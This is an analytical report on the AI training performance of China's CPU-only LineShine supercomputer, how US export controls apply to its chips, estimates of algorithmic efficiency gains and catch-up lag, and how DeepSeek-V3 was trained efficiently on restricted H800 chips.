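The faster of the two AI results comes from a model that restores satellite images after extreme compression. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 6.3 billion parameters. It learns what the Earth's surface usually looks like and fills in the detail that compression removed. It is a transformer, the same general design as a language model, and it uses all of its parameters on every piece of input.

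The team ran it on 20,480 of LineShine's nodes, each of which holds two LX2s. It sustained 1.54 exaFLOP/s. The paper also gives a peak of 2.16 exaFLOP/s, which counts only the time the processors spent calculating and ignores the time they spent exchanging data or reading it from storage. The 40,960 processors have a combined 16-bit peak of

40,960 × (241.2 × 10^12) ≈ 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s,

so utilisation was about 16%. Even the calculation-only figure is just 22% of the peak.

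Zhang and colleagues blame the memory and the software. Each group of 38 cores has 4 gigabytes of HBM, which it can read at 450 gigabytes per second. Reading from HBM attached to the other processor is slower, at 45 gigabytes per second. Since 4 gigabytes can't hold everything that training needs, the software has to keep moving data between the fast memory and the slow memory. Standard AI software was also a poor fit because it was designed for GPUs. Overhead in PyTorch, the usual toolkit, took up 24% of the running time until the team rewrote that part and reduced it to 2%.

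Their other changes had a larger effect. On a single node, one training step took 51 seconds with the vendor's mathematical routines. Better use of the HBM reduced this to 26 seconds, and new routines for the matrix engines reduced it to under 8. The final version took 5 seconds. Software changes alone made the step ten times faster, which suggests that LineShine's users are still learning how to program it and that 16% may not be the limit.

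GPU clusters usually do better, though not always. Zhang and colleagues list a run by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that reached 55% on 12,288 A100s, and a climate model that reached only about 16% on 65,536 AMD GPUs. The other CPU run on their list reached about 2% on 16,384 of the processors in Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that also has Arm cores and HBM.

If an H100 runs at 40% utilisation, LineShine's 1.54 exaFLOP/s is equal to

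(1.54 × 10^18) ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 3,900 H100s.

It therefore took more than ten LX2s to do the work of one H100. The H100's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of four, and the gap in utilisation accounts for the rest.

Zhang and colleagues timed only twenty training steps and averaged the last ten. Each step processed 252 million tokens, so by the usual rule it needed 6 × (6.3 × 10^9) × (252 × 10^6) ≈ 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP. At the sustained speed, that would take about six seconds per step, or two minutes for all twenty.

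They also report that the full machine brought the model to a certain error level in 50 steps, whereas four nodes had not reached it after more than 5,000. This may not be a strong argument for a huge machine, because the four-node model could simply have seen too little data. If each node handled the same amount of data per step in both cases, 5,000 steps on four nodes cover slightly less data than one step on 20,480 nodes.

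The other result comes from *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that predicts the forces between atoms. The model is a mixture of experts with 11.5 billion parameters, of which 2.9 billion are active at a time, and it needs 32-bit numbers for accuracy. It ran at 1.2 exaFLOP/s on LineShine, or 24% of the 32-bit peak. On another supercomputer, which has about 45,000 GPU-type processors, it reached 1.0 exaFLOP/s, or 36% of that machine's peak.

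LineShine's theoretical speed doubles when it switches from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, yet the satellite model ran only 28% faster than the atomic one. The models are too different for a clean comparison, but such a small gain would be expected if the machine's speed were limited by moving data rather than by arithmetic.

### How long would a language model take?

At 1.54 exaFLOP/s, a run of DeepSeek-V3's size (about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) would take

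(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (1.54 × 10^18) ≈ 2.1 million seconds, or about 25 days.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take just over two years. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's parameters at that amount of training compute.

These figures assume that a language model would run as efficiently as the satellite model, and would do so for weeks instead of minutes. Batch size is one reason to doubt this. After each batch, the processors have to combine their corrections to the model, so a larger batch means more calculation between exchanges. DeepSeek-V3's batches grew to about 63 million tokens, a quarter of the 252 million in the satellite run. Developers can't just enlarge the batches, because beyond some size the extra examples improve the model very little.

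Smaller batches would reduce LineShine's overall speed. The gap between 1.54 and 2.16 exaFLOP/s means that LineShine spent about 29% of its time on communication and storage. If batches were a quarter of the size and communication and storage took as long per step, the overall speed would fall to roughly 0.83 exaFLOP/s. The table shows how much the answer depends on such assumptions.

| Assumption | Speed (exaFLOP/s) | DeepSeek-V3-sized run | 10^26 FLOP run |
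|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 63 million tokens | 0.83 | 46 days | 3.8 years |
| Same efficiency as the satellite model | 1.54 | 25 days | 2.1 years |
| No time lost to communication or storage | 2.16 | 18 days | 1.5 years |
| 40% utilisation | 3.95 | 10 days | 10 months |

Model size also matters because training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter's correction history as well as its value. The satellite model needs about 100 gigabytes, which fits in one LineShine node. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would need almost 11 terabytes, spread over at least 19 nodes. Because it is a mixture of experts, its tokens would also have to move constantly between those nodes. Some of the 40,960 processors would also fail over several weeks, and each restart would delay training.

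The cost of electricity wouldn't prevent a training run of DeepSeek-V3's size. Dongarra gives the full system's power as 42 megawatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Matsuoka assumes for datacentres, 25 days would cost about $2 million. LineShine's managers might be less willing to give up 25 days of computing time, since it is a national research machine with many other users. According to Dongarra, 14 entries for the Gordon Bell prizes, the main awards in supercomputing, used the machine in 2026.

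LineShine compares much worse with accelerators on larger training runs. Finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in a month would take about 25 LineShines and close to a gigawatt of power. According to Matsuoka, xAI's Colossus 1 datacentre has more than 200,000 accelerators and uses roughly 300 megawatts. If they were all only as fast as H100s, they would finish the same run in about two weeks at 40% utilisation.

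As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a large language model trained on LineShine. The published AI work on the machine is scientific and includes weather prediction, drug discovery and the two models above.

In 2022, a team led from Tsinghua University described BaGuaLu, an earlier system for training very large models on a different Chinese machine, a new Sunway supercomputer. Sunway machines have no separate GPUs and use Chinese-designed processors with hundreds of simple cores. BaGuaLu used more than 37 million cores to train a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at just over 1 exaFLOP/s. The parameter count overstates the achievement because the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The team was demonstrating speed and did not release a finished model of that size.

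A Chinese machine without GPUs had passed 10^18 FLOP/s in AI training four years before LineShine. In those four years, China's leading developers kept buying Nvidia's chips and, increasingly, Huawei's. They clearly didn't treat the state supercomputer as a substitute, perhaps because they had trouble getting time on it or found it too hard to program.

### The argument for dropping GPUs

Some supercomputing experts think the LX2 points to a better design, regardless of what happens to the export controls. Dongarra took up the question with Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka, two other prominent figures in the field, in the 2026 paper *Do We Still Need GPUs?* Dongarra's LineShine report describes matrix engines inside the CPU as a new strategic direction for supercomputers, in contrast to GPUs attached as external accelerators.

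A CPU-only supercomputer is most attractive for programs that mix AI with other kinds of calculation. In many GPU machines, the CPU and GPU have separate memories, so data has to cross a link when work passes between them. An LX2 core can run part of a physics simulation and then part of a neural network on data in the same memory. One LineShine project screened 10 trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours by alternating between fast AI predictions and slower physical simulations. In a climate model, neural networks replaced some of the physics calculations and reduced the computing needed by 62%. Zhang and colleagues add that CPUs are good at preparing data and coordinating complicated jobs, which they expect to matter more as scientists combine training, simulation and software agents.

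Pretraining a language model involves much less of this mixing, so a chip that gives more of its area and power to matrix engines will do it faster. For pretraining, the LX2's 304 flexible cores mostly take up area and power that matrix engines could use.

Systems with GPUs can have shared memory too. El Capitan's AMD MI300A chips put CPU cores and a GPU in one package with a single memory. The two designs are converging, and part of the disagreement is about what to call the result. The LX2 is good evidence that a scientific supercomputer can do without separate GPUs. But for a developer who only wants to train language models, a chip with a quarter of an H100's speed at the same power is a poor choice unless better ones are unavailable.

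### Do the export controls cover the LX2?

The US controls apply to any CPU that is fast enough, and the LX2 is. It does 960 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, so its TPP (speed times bit length) is

960 × 8 = 7,680.

That is 1.6 times the limit of 4,800. An American company would need a licence to sell such a chip to China.

The LX2 exceeds the limit only because of its 8-bit speed. Its score is about 3,860 at 16, 32 and 64 bits. Removing the fast 8-bit mode still wouldn't exempt the chip from the rules, because a datacentre chip with that score avoids the lower tier of controls only if its area is more than about 2,400 square millimetres. The LX2 has two main dies (pieces of silicon), and the machines that print advanced chips can't normally make a die larger than about 860 square millimetres, so the two together would normally total no more than about 1,720.

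The National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, which houses LineShine, is also restricted as a buyer. The US government put it on the Entity List in April 2021, so companies need a licence to supply it with American goods. The provision on supercomputers would apply too, since it covers machines with at least 100 petaFLOP/s (0.1 exaFLOP/s) at 64 bits within a limited volume, and LineShine's peak is 27 times that threshold.

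None of this stops a Chinese centre from using a chip that a Chinese company designed and a Chinese factory made. It isn't certain that LineShine uses such a chip. Dongarra writes that the manufacturer and the fabrication process "are not stated". In *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) calls the processors domestically developed, which could describe the design alone. Work on the hardware began in 2023, after the first chip controls. A foreign factory that relies on American technology, such as TSMC's, could not legally have made the LX2 for this customer without a US licence.

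It is also unclear who made the HBM. Each LX2 has eight stacks, so the whole machine contains about 363,000. Each stack holds 4 gigabytes, compared with 16 for each stack in an H100, and delivers up to 500 gigabytes per second. The December 2024 rule controls HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of the usual size, around 110 square millimetres, would exceed that limit, at about 4.5. Matsuoka includes domestic HBM in what he calls China's "full-stack decoupling" from foreign technology. The stacks' small capacity would be consistent with a new Chinese producer, since short stacks are easier to make than tall ones, but also with stockpiled older foreign memory.

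If the LX2 is entirely Chinese, LineShine is an example of training on processors that the United States cannot withhold. Like Huawei's AI chips, it still depends on advanced chip factories and on HBM, which the United States also restricts. LineShine took about 91,000 large dies to build, and at the speeds measured so far it trains models about as fast as a cluster of a few thousand H100s. As long as China's advanced factories have limited capacity, making CPUs like the LX2 leaves fewer wafers for dedicated AI chips, which can do more training with the same silicon.

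## How much computing can better algorithms replace?

At the speeds its users have reached so far, LineShine would take about two years to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms would shorten that without any new hardware, and the chip controls don't stop anyone in China from reading about them in published papers. By most estimates, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls several-fold each year. Limits on chips may still matter, because the companies with the most chips can use better algorithms too, and some evidence suggests that they gain more from them.

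### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Effective compute puts chips and algorithms on one scale:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is measured relative to a starting date. If 2026 methods need a sixth of the FLOP that 2025 methods needed for the same performance, efficiency has risen sixfold, and a 10^25 FLOP training run in 2026 has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 terms.

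Researchers mostly infer gains in algorithmic efficiency from improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. In an early example, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the research group Epoch AI compared 231 language models by training compute, date and loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Newer models were usually bigger too, which weakens the estimate because it is hard to separate the effects of size and method.

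*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay revised in February 2026, compares that figure with two similar ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. Researchers who tracked the prices of open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware estimated a threefold annual gain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead of loss. Models tend to master a test within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. The team linked 38 of them with a formula:

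score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The team found the values that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models. This step uses no dates or training compute, so they could compare the capabilities with both afterwards. They estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

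Because the method reduces everything a model can do to one number, it underrated some Claude models on coding, for example, and overrated several on a test with images. Test scores also reflect post-training, which Epoch AI's earlier estimate left out. This may explain part of the difference between the threefold and sixfold estimates.

A far higher figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with record-low training compute, and finds that efficiency improves roughly 16 to 60 times a year. The model that reaches a given level with the least compute may owe a lot to stronger existing models, for example if its developer trained it on their outputs. The figure is therefore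 safer to read as a measure of how fast followers can imitate than of how fast the frontier itself becomes more efficient.

All of these numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also questions the term "algorithmic progress", since most of the gain might come from better training data.

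Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested that idea by training their own models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year.

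### Small training runs gain less

A gain of 1.9 times a year is well below the other estimates. The size of the experiments is a likely reason, because DeepSeek-V3 took about 330,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. They point out that many improvements to model design, mixture of experts among them, mainly made it possible to use more compute at all. Small runs don't show that benefit. (Their result for data could err the other way, since careful filtering may matter less for large models.)

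*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, examines gains in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023. An earlier estimate put the total gain at 22,000 times, but the individual innovations the team tested in small experiments explained less than a factor of ten. Much of the rest came from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, whose advantage grew with the amount of compute. The team concludes that developers using the most compute became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while algorithmic progress for smaller developers was closer to the pace of hardware progress.

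Scale also affects how a company would measure its own gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a gain of

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3 times.

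Now suppose it runs the new algorithms with only 10^25 FLOP, and the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result. The gain is then 2.5 times. A Chinese developer that couldn't buy more chips in 2026 would get this smaller gain.

Davidson's example is mild because only one year passes between the two models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme one. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose that capability equals

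min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. A rich developer has T = 100 and a poor one has T = 10. If A rises from 10 to 100, the rich developer's capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. The poor developer's stays at 100, and no further improvement in algorithms will raise it.

Nobody thinks the real relationship is that stark. The same paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were working at ever larger scale. A country short of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms suited to smaller scale. Still, if large runs have gained the most from past innovations, we should be cautious about applying the sixfold figure to a developer with far less compute.

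### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in late 2026

The estimates above are based on public models, and Western companies rarely publish how much compute they used. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released some of their internal measurements as part of a debate about slowing AI development.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of training compute had usually been too high. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at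 the frontier in future without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

Several Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take almost ten months to perform 10^26 FLOP. A training run of that size is therefore difficult but possible for a Chinese company, and many Claude models needed considerably less computing.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. But "most" allows exceptions, and in a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. His working guess for Fable 5 is 3 × 10^26. Anthropic also had a policy reason to publish the figure. California's and New York's AI laws use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for regulating models, and the company has argued since June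 2026 for lowering it to 10^25. The motive doesn't make the statement false, but "most" and "under" are less precise than a list of models and their compute would have been.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

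Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from compute and data, would suggest a slowdown rather than a sevenfold acceleration, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Better algorithms are a natural explanation for the acceleration, but better data or a bigger run could also contribute, and loss alone doesn't show how much each did. The acceleration therefore can't be read as a sevenfold gain in efficiency.

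The measurement is also in doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions the small test sample and a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. According to 机器之心, METR put the acceleration at 4 to 10 times, and overall capability did not speed up as much.

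Anthropic's own loss figures, which the same article lists, show a smaller change. Loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months to February 2025. Including unreleased models, it fell by 0.025 in the seven months to November 2026, which is between two and three times as fast. Counting only released models, the recent pace is about a quarter faster than the old one.

Pretraining loss also does not measure the effects of post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, have the same loss of 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a better loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. Much of the progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reinforcement learning and other post-training, so a developer that copied only the pretraining methods would have fallen behind.

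### How long does it take to catch up?

Suppose a leader trains a model today, and a follower has k times less compute. The follower can match that model once algorithms have become k times more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, it has improved by g^t after t years, and solving g^t = k gives the delay:

lag in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a tenth of the compute and a sixfold yearly gain, the lag is 2.30 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months. With a threefold gain, it is about 25 months. The table shows the lag in months for other values.

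| Yearly efficiency gain | 3 times less compute | 10 times less compute | 100 times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han's small runs) | 21 | 43 | 86 |
| 3 times | 12 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 60 times (MIRI's upper figure) | 3 | 7 | 13 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the compute disadvantage, so a hundredfold disadvantage causes only twice the delay of a tenfold one. The United States would therefore have to restrict compute very heavily to add another year of delay.

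The formula assumes that both sides have the same algorithms at the same time. If improvements reach the follower six months late, the lag is six months longer. Leading companies keep methods secret. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how fast research was moving at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that secrecy could considerably slow developers with small budgets, but argues that they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

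It also assumes that the leader's advantage stays at k and that the follower's compute doesn't grow. If both sides tripled their compute every year, the follower's own growth would help it reach the leader's old level, and the lag would fall from 15 months to just under ten. If only the leader tripled its compute, the lag would grow by about seven months every year. Chip controls are meant to create something like this second case.

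The formula's other weakness is that it assumes the same efficiency gain for both sides. If efficiency improves more slowly for smaller training runs, a follower should use a higher row of the table than the leader, and the true lag is longer than the formula gives.

### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two consequences of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance as the cost of reaching it falls. The performance effect is that each developer gets more performance from the compute it has, so those with the most compute tend to reach new capabilities first.

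Suppose one developer starts with effective compute of 1 and another with 10, and both grow sixfold a year. After about 15 months, the first reaches 10 and can build what only the second could build at the start. By then the second has reached 100, so the first is still about 15 months behind.

People who think efficiency defeats chip controls usually focus on the access effect, while their opponents usually focus on the performance effect. Both views appeared in the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's disclosure. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on which model is dangerous. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, training an equally capable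 model would still take 10^26 FLOP, and training one as good as Fable 5.2 would take more.

Which effect matters more depends on the purpose of the controls. BIS cited weapons design, military decisions and surveillance. Software that recognises faces or sorts intercepted messages needs to reach a certain level of performance, and it remains useful even if American models are better. The controls can only delay such uses. But where each side's systems work directly against the other's, as in attacking and defending computer networks, a steady lead of 15 months could matter a great deal.

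Kaplan's figures complicate the case for the performance effect, which works through the final training run only if the leader makes that run larger than its rivals can. If most Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP to train, Anthropic's advantage over a well-equipped Chinese company in those runs was smaller than their total chip supplies suggest. The rest of its lead must come from better methods and data, which its larger supply of chips may have helped it find.

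### Does finding better algorithms take compute as well?

If researchers can discover better algorithms on a few chips, a country under export controls can keep making its own improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers the most direct evidence that they can. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's open model Llama 3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

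Some of the most important ideas took little computing to develop. The experiments that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight GPUs, and a single H100 could repeat them in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they make a calculation faster without changing its result. Such innovations can still require a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory over many chips, needed a machine about as fast as 50 H100s.

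Barnett estimates that capping hardware at eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would capping total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

The compute needed to develop new algorithms is rising, though. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the number of operations used in experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware by a factor of about 2.1. If those trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will involve around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. That number of chips is still only a tenth of the number of H200s that several Chinese companies received.

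Barnett acknowledges that a count of published experiments is incomplete. It omits failed attempts and the later, larger tests that showed an idea still worked at scale. It covers only pretraining, and only innovations used in open models, while the leading American companies keep theirs private. It also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully, so the caps might have blocked fewer than half of the innovations.

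Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest a more serious problem. Researchers limited to small runs may discard an algorithm whose advantage appears only in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that limits on compute could make efficiency gains harder to discover as well as to use.

A laboratory also runs many experiments at once, and a shortage of chips means it can try fewer ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to represent this:

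speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A developer with as many staff as the leader but a tenth of the research compute would progress about a third as fast (0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35). The exponents are assumptions, so this is only a rough estimate.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. In response, Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute to test their ideas, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also treat research compute as a limit on progress. They roughly estimate that restricting work on new capabilities to 15% of AI companies' compute from January 2027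 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year.

These are models rather than experiments, but the companies' behaviour supports their conclusions. Kaplan, who argues that algorithms matter more than the size of a training run, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic uses compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

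Barnett's evidence and the bottleneck argument are largely compatible. A Chinese company with 10,000 good chips can test almost any single idea on Barnett's list, but an American company with ten times as many can test far more of them in the same month. The Chinese company can make up part of the difference by reading what others publish.

The disadvantage of having fewer chips may grow as AI takes over more of the research, because AI systems need chips to do that work. In Greenblatt's formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would then have roughly a tenth of the labour as well as a tenth of the research compute, and would progress at a tenth of the leader's speed instead of a third.

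## How did Chinese developers train strong models on restricted chips?

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer that did well with few chips. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. By late 2026, several Chinese internet companies had each received five times as many H200s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claims results for V3 comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further in reasoning. Later that month Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would still need so many chips.

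DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals, but for AI training the H800 is worse than the H100 only in the speed of its links to other chips. Most of V3's efficiency techniques therefore address the shortage of chips rather than the H800's slower links.

| Method | What it saves | Is the H800 weaker than the H100 here? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | No |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory space and traffic | No |
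| 8-bit numbers | Arithmetic time and memory | No |
| Overlapped scheduling | Time spent waiting for data from other chips | Yes, for links inside a server |

### Nine experts out of 257

Besides attention, a transformer has feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward block with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One of these experts processes all tokens. For each token, a routing step scores the other 256 on how well they suit it and picks the best eight. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

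Each expert has three blocks of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or about 44 million parameters. One layer therefore holds

257 × 44 million ≈ 11.3 billion expert parameters,

which agrees with the count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). A single token uses only

9 × 44 million ≈ 396 million

of them, or 3.5%. Every token also passes through the attention layers and a few other shared parts, which brings the active total to about 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters.

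A fair measure of how much compute mixture of experts saves compares designs at equal performance. The 18-fold figure doesn't do this, because an ordinary model with 671 billion parameters would probably have been better than V3. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, compared designs this way in small experiments for *Kimi K2* (2025). With eight experts active per token, a model with 384 experts needed 1.69 times less compute than one with 64 to reach the same loss, but only 1.15 times less than one with 256, the number in V3.

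The experts run on different chips, so a popular expert can overload its chip while other chips sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only the routing choice. After each training step, the software lowered the bonus by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raised it by 0.001 for underused ones.

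### A smaller attention memory

When a language model writes a token, its attention layers look back at the earlier tokens. For each earlier token they store keys, which help to judge its relevance, and values, which carry its content. V3 has 128 attention heads that work in parallel. In the standard design each head would store 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, so a token would take up

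128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per layer.

V3 stores a single list of 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values for every head, and 64 more that carry information about position. The total is 576, which is 57 times fewer than if it stored the keys and values themselves. At 16 bits per number, a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 7 gigabytes of memory instead of 400, and one H800 has 80 gigabytes.

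But few developers still used the standard design for large models by then. A common alternative lets groups of heads share keys and values. With eight shared sets, it stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, only 3.6 times as many as V3. V3's compression also does little for pretraining. DeepSeek adopted it to make inference more efficient, and efficient inference became important for training too when the company taught R1 to reason.

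### Training with 8-bit numbers

The H800's matrix engines can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. But eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, and the resulting rounding errors can ruin a long training run.

Software normally rescales a large block of numbers so that the biggest one just fits the 8-bit range. One unusually big number can then push many small ones to zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale for each small group of numbers, so an outlier could affect only its own group. Each group contained 128 numbers for the data flowing through the network, and a 128-by-128 square for the weights.

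The matrix engines caused another problem, because they keep only about 14 bits of precision while adding up 8-bit products. When DeepSeek tested sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. Its engineers therefore moved the running total to the chip's ordinary cores after every 128 products and continued adding there in 32-bit precision. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and routing, at 16 or 32 bits. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

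The export controls caused neither problem. The H100 has the same matrix engines, with the same speed and imprecision, so an American company could have benefited just as much from this method.

### Keeping the chips busy despite slow links

Mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but increases traffic between chips, because each token's data has to travel to the ones that hold its experts. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Without further measures, communication would have taken about as long as calculation.

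Inside a server, the H800s exchanged data at about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction. The data sheet's figure of 400 gigabytes per second is a theoretical peak that counts both directions. Between servers, data moved over InfiniBand network links at 50 gigabytes per second. To reduce traffic on these slower links, DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The token's data crossed InfiniBand once for each server, then travelled over the faster internal links to the chips holding those experts.

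DeepSeek also wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe. It divides the model's layers among 16 groups of chips, which work like stations on an assembly line. On an ordinary line, the later stations sit idle until the first work reaches them, and the earlier ones sit idle while the last work is finished. DualPipe shortens these gaps by feeding in work from both ends of the line. It also pairs up two pieces of work, so that a chip calculates on one while the data for the other is travelling. To manage communication, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, which left fewer for calculation.

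DeepSeek's most direct response to the H800's weakness was to avoid splitting each large multiplication among the chips in a server. Developers often use this technique, but it requires constant traffic over the links that Nvidia had slowed. DeepSeek saved enough memory to do without it, partly by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, so the average speed per chip was

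(3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) ÷ (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 340 trillion FLOP/s.

That is about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, which is normal for a large training run. It is only 17% of the 8-bit peak, so V3 was far from getting the full benefit of 8-bit arithmetic.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous cost of V3 comes from one multiplication. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. It then assumed a rental price of $2 per hour:

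2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

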